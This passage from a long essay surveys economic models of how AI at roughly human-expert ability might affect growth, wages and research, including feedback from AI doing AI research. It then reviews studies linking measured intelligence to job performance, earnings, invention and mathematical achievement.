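To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Firms therefore automate more tasks, including research tasks. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do slow it down.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate measured for American business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3 percent of them.

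In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people have to keep some essential tasks. The model leaves out the limits on land and energy that a real economy would run into. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

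*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that "the vast majority" of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up much. By the standard used here, the slow simulation never reaches a large effect this century, while the fast one has it from the start. But the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, and the American economy is not growing at that rate now, so its dates shouldn't be taken literally. The dates have also changed since March. In a May talk with the same title as the paper, Jones presented a newer version of the fast simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches that rate by 2040 and that this version uses a σ of 0.2.

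### Would moderate AGI follow the old pattern?

Both simulations treat AI as a continuation of ordinary automation, in which machines take over one task after another and the hardest tasks come last. A moderate AGI could do most cognitive tasks as soon as it existed. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That is true of a computer, but a moderate AGI could make such decisions about as well as a bright person.

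Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar complaint. Coey accepts the paper's model as an account of past growth but finds nothing in it that is particular to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all the tasks they can do, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. This is a good point, and the theory supports it. When σ is below 1, the tasks that hold back production take a growing share of spending, so a company can earn more and more by automating one. But nursing and construction already cost a great deal, and companies have not found them easy to automate.

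Coey also suggests adding "digital labor" to the model, which investment could expand much faster than the human workforce. This would combine the models in this section with those in the previous one. Digital labor would weaken the bottlenecks in cognitive work, because more copies of an AI can soon remove the shortage in any task it can do. It would leave the physical bottlenecks in place if the AI has no hands to do the work.

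Coey also suggests letting people and machines work on a task together, which applies to physical work as well. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines do each task. An electrician who uses AI to find a fault might finish twice as many jobs a day, which would relieve a bottleneck without automating it. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to propose than to model, and gives no estimate of how much faster growth would be.

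Cunningham does not count a world with such bottlenecks as having AGI, and so takes Jones and Tonetti's modest forecasts to mean that they expect AGI to be decades away. Their model supports this reading, since growth in it explodes once machines can do everything. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes work that is essential for growth from work that is not, and reaches a compatible result. If AGI can do all the essential work, output grows in step with computing power, even if people keep some other jobs. For instance, live theatre could stay entirely human without slowing the construction of power plants. The models therefore disagree less than their forecasts suggest. The remaining dispute is about how soon AI will be able to do the last essential tasks. Most of the tasks that might be last involve physical work.

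### Intelligence needs something to control

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, build their model around that difference in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they belong to the physical sector because someone has to be there.

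They treat the two sectors as complements with a σ of 0.6, a value taken from studies of machines and workers in American manufacturing. They reason that intelligence helps people use physical things well but can't replace those things. For example, better control software lets a car factory waste less and produce more, but only up to the mechanical limits of its machines.

Returns to intelligence level off in this model for the same reason as in the formula above. As the output of the intelligence sector grows without limit, its term in the sum goes to zero, and total output approaches a fixed multiple of physical output. If intelligence work earns half of all income and σ is 0.6, that ceiling is 2.8 times present output. Kording and Marinescu also assume that doubling both AI and labour in the intelligence sector gives slightly less than twice as much useful intelligence, so output approaches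 the ceiling a little more slowly.

Kording and Marinescu simulate wages as AI takes over intelligence work and people move into physical jobs. They chose some of the inputs to illustrate possible patterns, so the simulations are not forecasts. With a fixed amount of AI, wages rise and then fall. If AI takes over all intelligence work within five years and the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If the intelligence and physical sectors are instead substitutes, with a σ of 1.33, more AI keeps raising output and wages without a ceiling.

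The ceiling also holds only for a given amount of physical capital. Kording and Marinescu expect that owners would invest more in machines and buildings if workers moved into physical jobs, but their simulations don't include this. A moderate AGI could help to design factories and organise their construction, which would raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu justify their focus on fixed physical inputs by pointing out that AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots. The cost of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. So AI could come close to the ceiling long before the physical economy had grown much.

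### What would be left without good robots

A moderate AGI without a capable body could write software, do the accounts, plan a building and advise a nurse, but it could not install wiring, lift a patient or repair a pump. About 30 percent of American workers have jobs that require them to use their feet or legs, according to figures in Kording and Marinescu, and manual occupations account for 44 percent of employment and 30 percent of earnings. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Negotiating the deal takes no physical skill but may require a person whom the other side trusts.

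The three-part economy used above gives a rough limit on output. Suppose AI does all cognitive work for free, machines and buildings also become unlimited, and every worker moves into the remaining physical jobs. If people are no more productive in those jobs than now, output can rise to at most 3.2 times its present level at σ = 0.3, or 6 times at σ = 0.5. Reaching these levels over 20 years would mean growth of about 6 or 9 percent a year from AI alone. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year could not last, because the economy would reach even the higher limit in less than seven years. Better tools and methods would raise the limit, but people have to test many of them in a laboratory or workshop. In Korinek and colleagues' model, physical tasks slow research so much that faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They consider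 this a lower bound, because they leave out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

The limit disappears if robots become good and cheap enough. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that match a typical human worker around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blog argues that software no longer holds robots back much and that most of what remains is ordinary hardware engineering. It also points out that σ across human tasks no longer matters once people do none of the essential ones. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links.

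Others doubt that better AI would quickly lead to good robots. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics depends on more than intelligence, and that predictions of very fast progress rarely specify the problems AI would have to solve. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that even if robots improved as fast as AI models, manufacturing enough of them could still be a bottleneck. A robot that can do an electrician's job has little effect on growth while there are only a few thousand of them. People would have to build the first robot factories, and the mines and power plants that supply them, at roughly the speed they build such things now.

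## Models in which the level of ability matters

A large group of minds can do more work than a small one, but it may still fail at a problem that a single more intelligent mind would solve. The growth models considered so far cannot represent this limit.

Standard growth models add researchers together in proportion to their productivity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same arithmetic implies that enough copies of a weak AI would equal any stronger one.

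If many weaker minds cannot replace a stronger one in most valuable work, 100 million AI copies at IQ 120 might achieve little beyond what the 31 million Americans at or above that level already achieve. Four recent economic models, including Tadepalli's, describe how the effects of AI would vary with its ability. The models are theoretical and their numbers are illustrative. None of them measures ability in IQ points, so the IQ figures below are rough conversions to show how each model works.

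### Workers who pass hard problems to solvers

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) start with an economy in which people differ only in knowledge. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Each job brings one problem of unknown difficulty, and solving it produces one unit of output. Someone who is stuck can ask a person who knows more, but every question takes up a fraction h of the helper's working time, even if the helper doesn't know the answer.

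Firms respond by giving ordinary jobs to people who know less, the workers, and keeping those who know more, the solvers, free for the exceptions. The number of workers one solver can help is:

Team size = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − workers' knowledge)]

More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so their teams are larger. In their illustrations, Ide and Talamàs often set h to 0.5 and spread knowledge evenly, so that a person at the 60th percentile solves 60 percent of problems. People below the 76th percentile are then workers, those above it are solvers, and teams have between 2 and 8.5 workers. Output is 0.69 units per person, compared with 0.50 if everybody worked alone.

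All AI agents in this economy have the same fixed level of knowledge. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there are still more jobs than people and agents can do. Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if its knowledge matches that of someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it matches that of someone who was a solver.

Basic AI takes over ordinary jobs. The best solvers switch from helping people to helping AI agents, while the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers. The remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before. Advanced AI instead answers the questions of the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest human solvers move into ordinary jobs.

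Solving the model with the numbers above gives the following wages, where 1 is the value of a solved problem. The basic AI has a knowledge level of 0.425, which is one of the paper's examples. The advanced AI has a level of 0.91, because an IQ of 120 is at about the 91st percentile.

| Person's place in the knowledge ranking | Before AI | With basic AI | With advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
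| Bottom | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 50th percentile | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 91st percentile | 1.17 | 1.69 | 0.91 |
| Top | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People who know about as much as the AI always lose, because AI agents are perfect substitutes for them. The most knowledgeable people always gain, since they can use cheap agents for ordinary jobs and apply their own knowledge to the exceptions. The least knowledgeable people gain only if the AI is good enough. Total labour income and total output rise whether or not it is.

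On these numbers, the whole band from IQ 120 to 150 counts as advanced, because the boundary, the 76th percentile, is an IQ of about 111. But the boundary depends on h, the time it takes to help someone. If h is 0.1, a solver can help many more people, so the economy needs fewer solvers and the boundary moves up to the 95th percentile, an IQ of about 125. An AI at 120 would then be basic and one at 130 advanced. Ide and Talamàs similarly say that the same AI could be basic in a rich country with good communications and advanced in a poorer one.

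Between IQ 120 and 150, firm size changes far more than output does. With h at 0.5, one human solver could support 22 agents at IQ 120, 88 at IQ 130 and about 4,600 at IQ 150, because abler agents ask for help less often. But an agent working alone solves 91 percent of its problems at IQ 120 and nearly 100 percent at IQ 150, an improvement of only 10 percent. These illustrative figures assume, without evidence, that a person's IQ percentile equals the share of problems that person can solve.

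No firm in the model uses one AI agent to help another, because both know the same things. Agents at IQ 120 would leave the hardest 9 percent of problems to people who know more, no matter how many agents there were. So the objection about weaker minds holds in this model, but the effect is small because every solved problem is worth the same. If the hardest 9 percent included the design of a new chip or a cure for a common cancer, the loss could be much larger than 9 percent.

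### Why autonomy raises output

The wage table is for AI agents that can do a job from start to finish. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, either for technical reasons or because the law forbids more. Every unit of output then still takes a person's time, so even an AI that can solve every problem cannot raise output above one unit per person, which is 44 percent above the level before AI.

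An adviser at IQ 120 would provide most of this gain, because it would raise output by at least 31 percent. If a whole economy gained that much over ten years, its annual growth would rise by almost 3 percentage points, enough for a large economic effect. But the model covers only knowledge work, and the extra growth would stop once everybody had an adviser.

An autonomous agent can do a job that no person is available to do, so each additional copy at IQ 120 adds 0.91 units of output until the jobs run out. Output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises, because some computing power goes unused when AI can only advise. But the least able people would prefer AI that only advises. They would earn 0.91 with an adviser at IQ 120 and 0.46 with an autonomous agent of the same ability, because the advice would be free and no agent would compete for their jobs.

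### Known answers and new ones

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes more sharply between kinds of mind. In its model, all questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Questions close together have similar answers, so a known answer is a good guide to nearby questions but a poor one to distant ones.

Routine workers only extrapolate from what is known. Beyond a certain distance, which can be called their reach, their guesses are too unreliable to act on. Geniuses can work out a correct answer to any question, but the effort rises with the square of the distance:

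Value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − (distance ÷ reach)

Value of a genius's answer = 1 − (η × distance²)

A higher η means a less efficient genius. The paper introduces geniuses with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, but its more ordinary examples include specialists who diagnose unusual cases and scientists who invent new algorithms. Its routine workers include junior doctors who apply standard diagnoses and programmers who implement known algorithms. Many of the specialists and scientists presumably have IQs between 120 and 150, so a moderate AGI could probably do some of the work that geniuses do in this model.

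In this model, a merely competent AI, which can only apply known answers, adds nothing to the total value of answers. Agrawal and colleagues assume there are already enough routine workers to answer every question that such workers can answer, and adding more would not help with the others. In reality, such an AI could make routine answers cheaper, but the model does not include the cost of workers.

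The effect is large as soon as AI can work out any new answers. Suppose routine workers have a reach of 0.25 and a human genius has an η of 1. If we ignore the few human geniuses, the total value of all answers depends on the AI as follows.

| Who answers the questions | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Routine workers only | 0.25 |
| Unlimited AI with an η of 8 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited AI with an η of 2 | 0.83 |
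| Unlimited AI with an η of 1, equal to a human genius | 0.92 |

An AI that needs eight times as much effort as a human genius to answer the same question almost doubles the total. If the AI needs only twice as much effort, the total more than triples, and matching the genius adds only another 10 percent. By these numbers, a moderate AGI would achieve most of what was possible. However, the returns shrink partly because the model includes no questions that are more than 0.5 away from the known answer or worth more than 1. If there were valuable questions much further from the known answer, greater ability would continue to add value.

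With AI geniuses available, human geniuses would move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Firms would at first keep routine workers in their old roles, but would later replace them entirely if the AI's η was at most 1 ÷ reach², which is 16 in this example.

The model leaves out how discoveries build on each other, which is important for growth. Agrawal and colleagues describe the new knowledge as "ephemeral", meaning that nobody can build on a genius's answer afterwards. In reality, discoveries become known answers that bring nearby questions within reach of everyone else, including weaker copies. A few very able minds could therefore make many moderate ones more useful.

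### Who can hand work to the AI

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) is a comment on that paper by an economist who developed the theory of knowledge hierarchies. It argues that when computing power is cheap, the effect on workers depends more on whether AI is autonomous than on how much it knows. If AI is autonomous and there is more computing power than there are jobs, everybody who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. For an AI at IQ 120, this would be about 91 percent of people. If each job still requires a person, all the income goes to labour.

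Before a firm can give AI a new job, somebody has to specify the task, supply the data, check the result and accept liability for it. Garicano treats these as a packaging cost, and firms go on creating jobs for AI as long as that cost is lower than the value the AI produces. If an AI at IQ 120 solves 91 percent of problems, it is worth using whenever packaging costs less than 91 percent of the value of a solved problem. An AI that never failed would raise this limit only to 100 percent. In the model, ability above the moderate level therefore matters only for jobs that cost almost as much to package as they are worth. A more capable AI might also need less packaging, because it would ask better questions and check its own work, but the model doesn't include this.

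Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and a year later an AI called CheXNet beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Their pay has since reached record levels. Scans vary more in hospitals than in test sets, liability keeps a person involved in each case, and much of the job is managing patients. This is only partial evidence about moderate AGI, which could talk to patients and colleagues as well as read scans, though liability would remain a problem.

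### Teams of people against a better AI

A person works in an organisation, and comparing an AI with one person at a time can therefore mislead. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate competence, how well someone does tasks, from coordination, how well they work with others. In their example a company needs both code and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A weakness in either skill holds the product back:

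Competence = 2 ÷ [(1 ÷ coding skill) + (1 ÷ writing skill)]

A coder or a writer working alone has a skill of 9 in one field and 1 in the other, and so a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, the harmonic mean of the two. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 3 in both has a competence of 3, which is higher than that of any of these people alone but lower than that of any evenly split team. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help, because identical copies have the same average skill as a single copy.

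The paper defines types of AI by whether they outperform the best people at every task and whether they exceed a threshold in coordination. Minimal AGI, the type closest to moderate AGI, meets neither condition but is at least as good as the average person working alone in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI meets only the first condition, and supercooperative AI meets only the second.

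With minimal AGI, all fourteen people in the example keep their jobs. They are six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. Pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 for the coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for the coordinators, because copies of the AI increase supply and lower the price of what the workers produce. The strength of human teams protects jobs here, but it does not prevent output from growing, because firms can run as many copies of the AI as they are willing to pay for.

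### The coordination threshold

Bigger teams can divide work more finely, and each member can build on what more colleagues have done. Each member also has more colleagues to keep up with. In the example, output per member is:

Competence × gain from dividing work × (1 + team size)^(coordination − 1)

The gain from dividing work levels off as a team grows. If coordination is below 1, the last factor keeps shrinking, so adding members beyond a certain best size makes a team less productive. If coordination is above 1, the last factor keeps growing and the best size is infinite. The example's formula gives these values for a competence of 1.

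| Coordination | Best team size | Output per member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 11.5 with a million members |

Below the threshold, an industry meets higher demand by adding more firms of about the same size. Above it, a larger firm always has lower costs than a smaller one, so in a large enough market a single AI firm ends up with almost all production. A slight improvement in coordination can therefore reorganise an industry even if it doesn't show up on any benchmark of individual ability. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition among AI providers and limits on capacity would probably stop one firm from taking over completely.

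The jump in concentration comes with a smaller rise in output. At a coordination of 1.05, going from a thousand to a million copies raises output per copy by only about 40 percent. Better teamwork alone would cause an explosion in output only if coordination were well above 1. Doubling competence, by contrast, doubles output per copy at any team size.

AI can also displace people suddenly before it reaches the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, AI has a competence of 4, human teams have 5, and a person and a copy cost the same. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human teams because their better coordination makes up for their lower competence, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

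The model does not tie coordination to IQ. Copies of a moderate AGI might cooperate unusually well because they are identical, can share all their working notes and have no careers to protect. Current AI teams are far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord implying that doubling the number of agents raises output by 39 to 60 percent, though these leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also report that the AI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to cooperation among agents. If a moderate AGI cooperated no better than this, a million copies would be worth much less than a million separate workers on any project they had to do together, though this would hardly matter if they worked on unrelated jobs.

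### Would a moderate AI stay moderate?

Moderate AGI could do AI research, and if it succeeded, the next system would be more capable. Tadepalli asks whether this feedback could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. Raising efficiency has the same effect as running more AI researchers.

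Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do to both improve fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to at least double both efficiency and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, the supply of AI researchers will not keep up as new ideas get harder to find. The ceiling follows the same formula as output when freed workers move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, automating half of research tasks would allow at most 5.9 times as much research, and automating 90 percent would allow about 370 times as much. Neither improvement can replace the other, because the tasks left to people would still limit research with unlimited AI copies, and a very broad AI with few copies would have too few for each task.

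Tadepalli estimates the two returns from recent history, where a return above 1 meets the condition. For efficiency, the paper compares the yearly fall in the cost of running AI at a given level of performance, a factor of about 2.5, with the yearly growth in research staff, a factor of about 2.4. The return is 1.07, barely above 1. For capability, it uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. Each doubling automates an estimated 60 percent of the research work that only people could still do. The return on capability is 3.45.

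Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations, which is a firmer result. If that is right, the number of AI researchers that companies can run limits progress more than the range of research tasks AI can do. This is surprising because the model starts from the assumption that more researchers cannot replace talent.

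Meeting the conditions would not necessarily make progress sudden either. In the model's long run, ten times as much cumulative research makes progress only about 17 percent faster if the return is 1.07, but ten times as fast if the return is 2.

The model only partly addresses the objection about first-year students. It reflects the fact that no number of students can do a research task that is beyond them. But within any task that AI can do, it counts several adequate results as equal to one excellent result. Choosing what to study is a single task, and Radford's value may have come mostly from making excellent choices rather than good ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out superhuman judgement about research directions. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could slow progress even with unlimited researchers, and it cannot describe fully automated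 research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more cautious result by a different method. It measures capability with an index from Epoch AI and calculates that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Its rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though the gain has been rising. The paper also calculates how many extra copies of a model would match a given rise in ability, using estimates of how far extra computation at the time of use can make up for less training. One point on the index is worth 16 to 35 percent more copies, and ten points are worth 4 to 20 times as many. Tadepalli distrusts this kind of exchange rate for research as a whole, and it may hold only for problems that yield to more attempts.

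Even if the conditions do not hold, AI would not stay at IQ 120 to 150. Both papers analyze the case of fixed inputs, but AI companies keep adding chips and researchers, so ability would continue to rise without self-sustaining acceleration. The best systems are therefore likely to pass through the stage of moderate AGI, perhaps within a few years. In the earlier example with slow adoption, growth took about four years to reach double its usual rate. By then the leading systems might be well beyond moderate ability, and it would be hard to tell whether they or the earlier, moderate systems had caused the faster growth.

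Even so, moderate systems could remain important, because firms would keep using them for work that needs nothing better. Ability could also rise in some fields and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. Narrow capabilities are enough to drive the feedback in AI research. An AI could become superhuman at making AI cheaper while its skills at law, sales or management stayed at the level of a person with an IQ near 130.

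### Where numbers can replace ability

The four models put the limits of copying in different places.

| Model | What more copies can supply | What they cannot supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ide and Talamàs | Jobs that need no more knowledge than the AI has | Solutions to harder problems |
| Agrawal and colleagues | New answers, if the AI can work them out at all | Any new answers, if it can only apply known ones |
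| Imas and colleagues | More firms of the best size | Skills that every copy lacks, or better coordination |
| Tadepalli | More work on research tasks that AI can do | Research tasks that it cannot do |

In each of these models, more copies can make up for lower ability on work that one copy can already do, but not on work that no copy can do. The objection about weaker minds therefore applies much more strongly to an AI that resembles a first-year student than to a moderate AGI. A moderate AGI could do most of the jobs that these papers give to solvers, geniuses and researchers, but not the work that only the very best people can do. None of the models estimates how much economic growth or military success depends on those people.

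The models also separate possible tasks from impossible ones too sharply. Suppose a copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a hard problem. If attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent, and somebody has to recognise a right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof or test a program, so many copies of moderate ability may replace a more able system in such work. A company choosing a strategy or a general fighting a battle cannot try 300 options and keep the best.

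## Studies of people: what higher measured intelligence adds to work, invention and soldiering

For about a century, researchers have compared people's scores on intelligence tests with what those people later achieved. Their results help estimate how much more a mind at IQ 120 or 150 gets done than an average one, which the growth models had to assume. The results cover only one of the five quantities, ability, because people think at roughly the same speed, have memories of roughly the same size, and cannot copy themselves.

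### Performance in ordinary jobs

Psychologists usually judge a hiring test by the correlation between employees' scores and their job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

For many years the standard figure for the correlation between general cognitive ability tests and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary of earlier research by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defend a much lower figure of 0.31, which they had first published a year earlier. The difference comes mostly from one statistical correction. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. Schmidt and Hunter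 scaled the correlations up to correct for this. But they took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants before hiring, while about 80 percent of all studies test existing employees who were hired in some other way. In those studies the range is usually not much narrower, so the correction made the result too high.

Sackett and colleagues leave out the correction wherever they see no sound basis for estimating it. Some psychologists object that this involves too many subjective decisions and makes the figure too low. But *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found an even lower correlation, 0.22, in studies from this century.

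These correlations give a rough estimate of output at each IQ if we assume that performance rises linearly with IQ and that one standard deviation of performance is worth 40 percent of an average worker's output. The true percentage is probably higher in complex jobs than in simple ones. In the estimates below, 1 is the output of an average worker.

| Correlation between IQ and performance | Output at IQ 120 | Output at IQ 150 | Gain from 120 to 150 |
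| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 (Schmidt and Hunter) | 1.27 | 1.68 | 32 percent |
| 0.31 (Sackett and colleagues) | 1.17 | 1.41 | 21 percent |
| 0.22 (data from this century) | 1.12 | 1.29 | 16 percent |

In the earlier growth formula, these outputs are values of q, the number of average workers that one copy can replace. Even the largest gain in the table is small compared with the 4.2-fold gain a copy gets from working all week without a break. Whether a moderate AGI was at the bottom or the top of its band would therefore matter little for jobs that people of average ability already do.

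The table can't be extended to all work. Hardly anyone in these studies has an IQ of 150, so the last two columns depend on the assumed straight line. The studies also compare people who hold the same job, so they can't measure the value of being able to do a job that most people could not do at all. That ability may be the main advantage of a very high IQ.

General ability is also no longer the best single predictor of performance. Sackett and colleagues ranked structured interviews first, at 0.42, and tests of job knowledge second, at 0.40. The job knowledge result favors the owner of a moderate AGI, who could give every copy the same knowledge at once, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately.

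### Earnings and top jobs

Pay is a cruder measure than performance, but governments have records of it for whole populations. In the Nordic countries, researchers can combine these records with the ability tests that nearly all young men took when called up for military service.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the study used their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45 (Fortune, 2023). Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at one standard deviation above the mean, equal to an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues think that family resources or luck explain extreme success better than ability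 does.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with records of 336,000 men in Finland and found no plateau. The results for the two countries are very similar up to the top tenth of earners. Above that point, average ability levels off in Sweden but rises even faster in Finland, where 29 percent of the top 1 percent of earners had received the highest of nine test grades. Terviö could not explain the difference. The two countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently, or some future top earners in Sweden may not have taken the test seriously.

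Terviö later extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. They found almost the same pattern in both, with the steepest rise at the top, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The agreement between these two samples, both larger than the Swedish one, suggests that the plateau is specific to Sweden or to the Swedish data.

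The studies agree more on how able top earners are. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 percent of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. That again corresponds to an IQ of roughly 115, below the 120 to 150 range for moderate AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, takes the finding as support for the view that the top performers in almost any field are extremely smart, but an average of 115 is weak support for that view.

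The earnings of very able people are more useful for predicting the effects of AI than the ability of very high earners. Terviö found that earnings rise steadily with test scores and a little faster near the top. Men in the top 1 percent of scores, an IQ of about 135 or more, had wages in the top 1 percent of all wage earners in 11 percent of the years studied. They were therefore about eleven times as likely as a randomly chosen worker to earn that much, though in most years their wages were below the top 1 percent.

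Running a large company appears to take more than intelligence. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114, and fewer than one in five heads of large companies were in the top 5 percent. The best predictor of becoming a chief executive was a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Together, these ratings, cognitive scores and height accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

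A moderate AGI would therefore score higher than most chief executives on the kind of test these men took at 18. That is not a reason to expect it to run a company better than they do, because it would also need persistence and judgement, which the test does not measure, and the trust of investors and staff.

### Invention

Very high ability matters more in invention. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) combined the Finnish army's test scores with tax records and European patent applications. Their sample was about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 had become inventors. They measured IQ with the part of the test that uses shapes and patterns.

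Men at the extreme top of the IQ range were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle. Family background could explain part of this gap, because the sons of educated and well-paid parents tend to have higher scores. Aghion and colleagues therefore compared men whose parents had similar incomes, education and jobs. Men between the 91st and 95th percentiles, with IQs of about 120 to 125, were 2.4 percentage points more likely to have become inventors than men slightly below average, with IQs of about 93 to 96. For men above the 95th percentile, the difference from the same group was 3.5 points. These differences are large, because only about 1 percent of all the men were inventors.

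IQ mattered much less for becoming a doctor or a lawyer than for becoming an inventor. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the finding that IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation the statistical model could explain in who became an inventor, and parental education for 16 percent. Parental education was the most important factor for doctors, at 40 percent, and for lawyers, at 53 percent. Medicine and law also require intelligence, but a well-prepared student of more ordinary ability can pass their entrance exams.

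However, 19 percent of the inventors came from the top 5 percent of the population by IQ, so the other 81 percent had an IQ below about 125. By this measure, a moderate AGI would be at least as able as most people who apply for patents. But a patent can be for a minor improvement, and a count of inventors doesn't show who made the important discoveries.

### Mathematics and major discoveries

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is the best-known attempt to find out whether differences in ability still matter among highly gifted people. It follows Americans who did extremely well on a university entrance test as children. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tracked 1,586 of them for more than 25 years. All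 were in the top 1 percent for their age, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135 or more. There was no sign that extra ability stopped mattering at that level, since those with higher mathematics scores by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults, even compared with people who had the same level of degree.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked further up the ability scale, following the 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8 percent of the group won gold medals. Each additional point was associated with later having 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations, and higher scorers were also more likely to win the field's highest honours. Gold medallists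 were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

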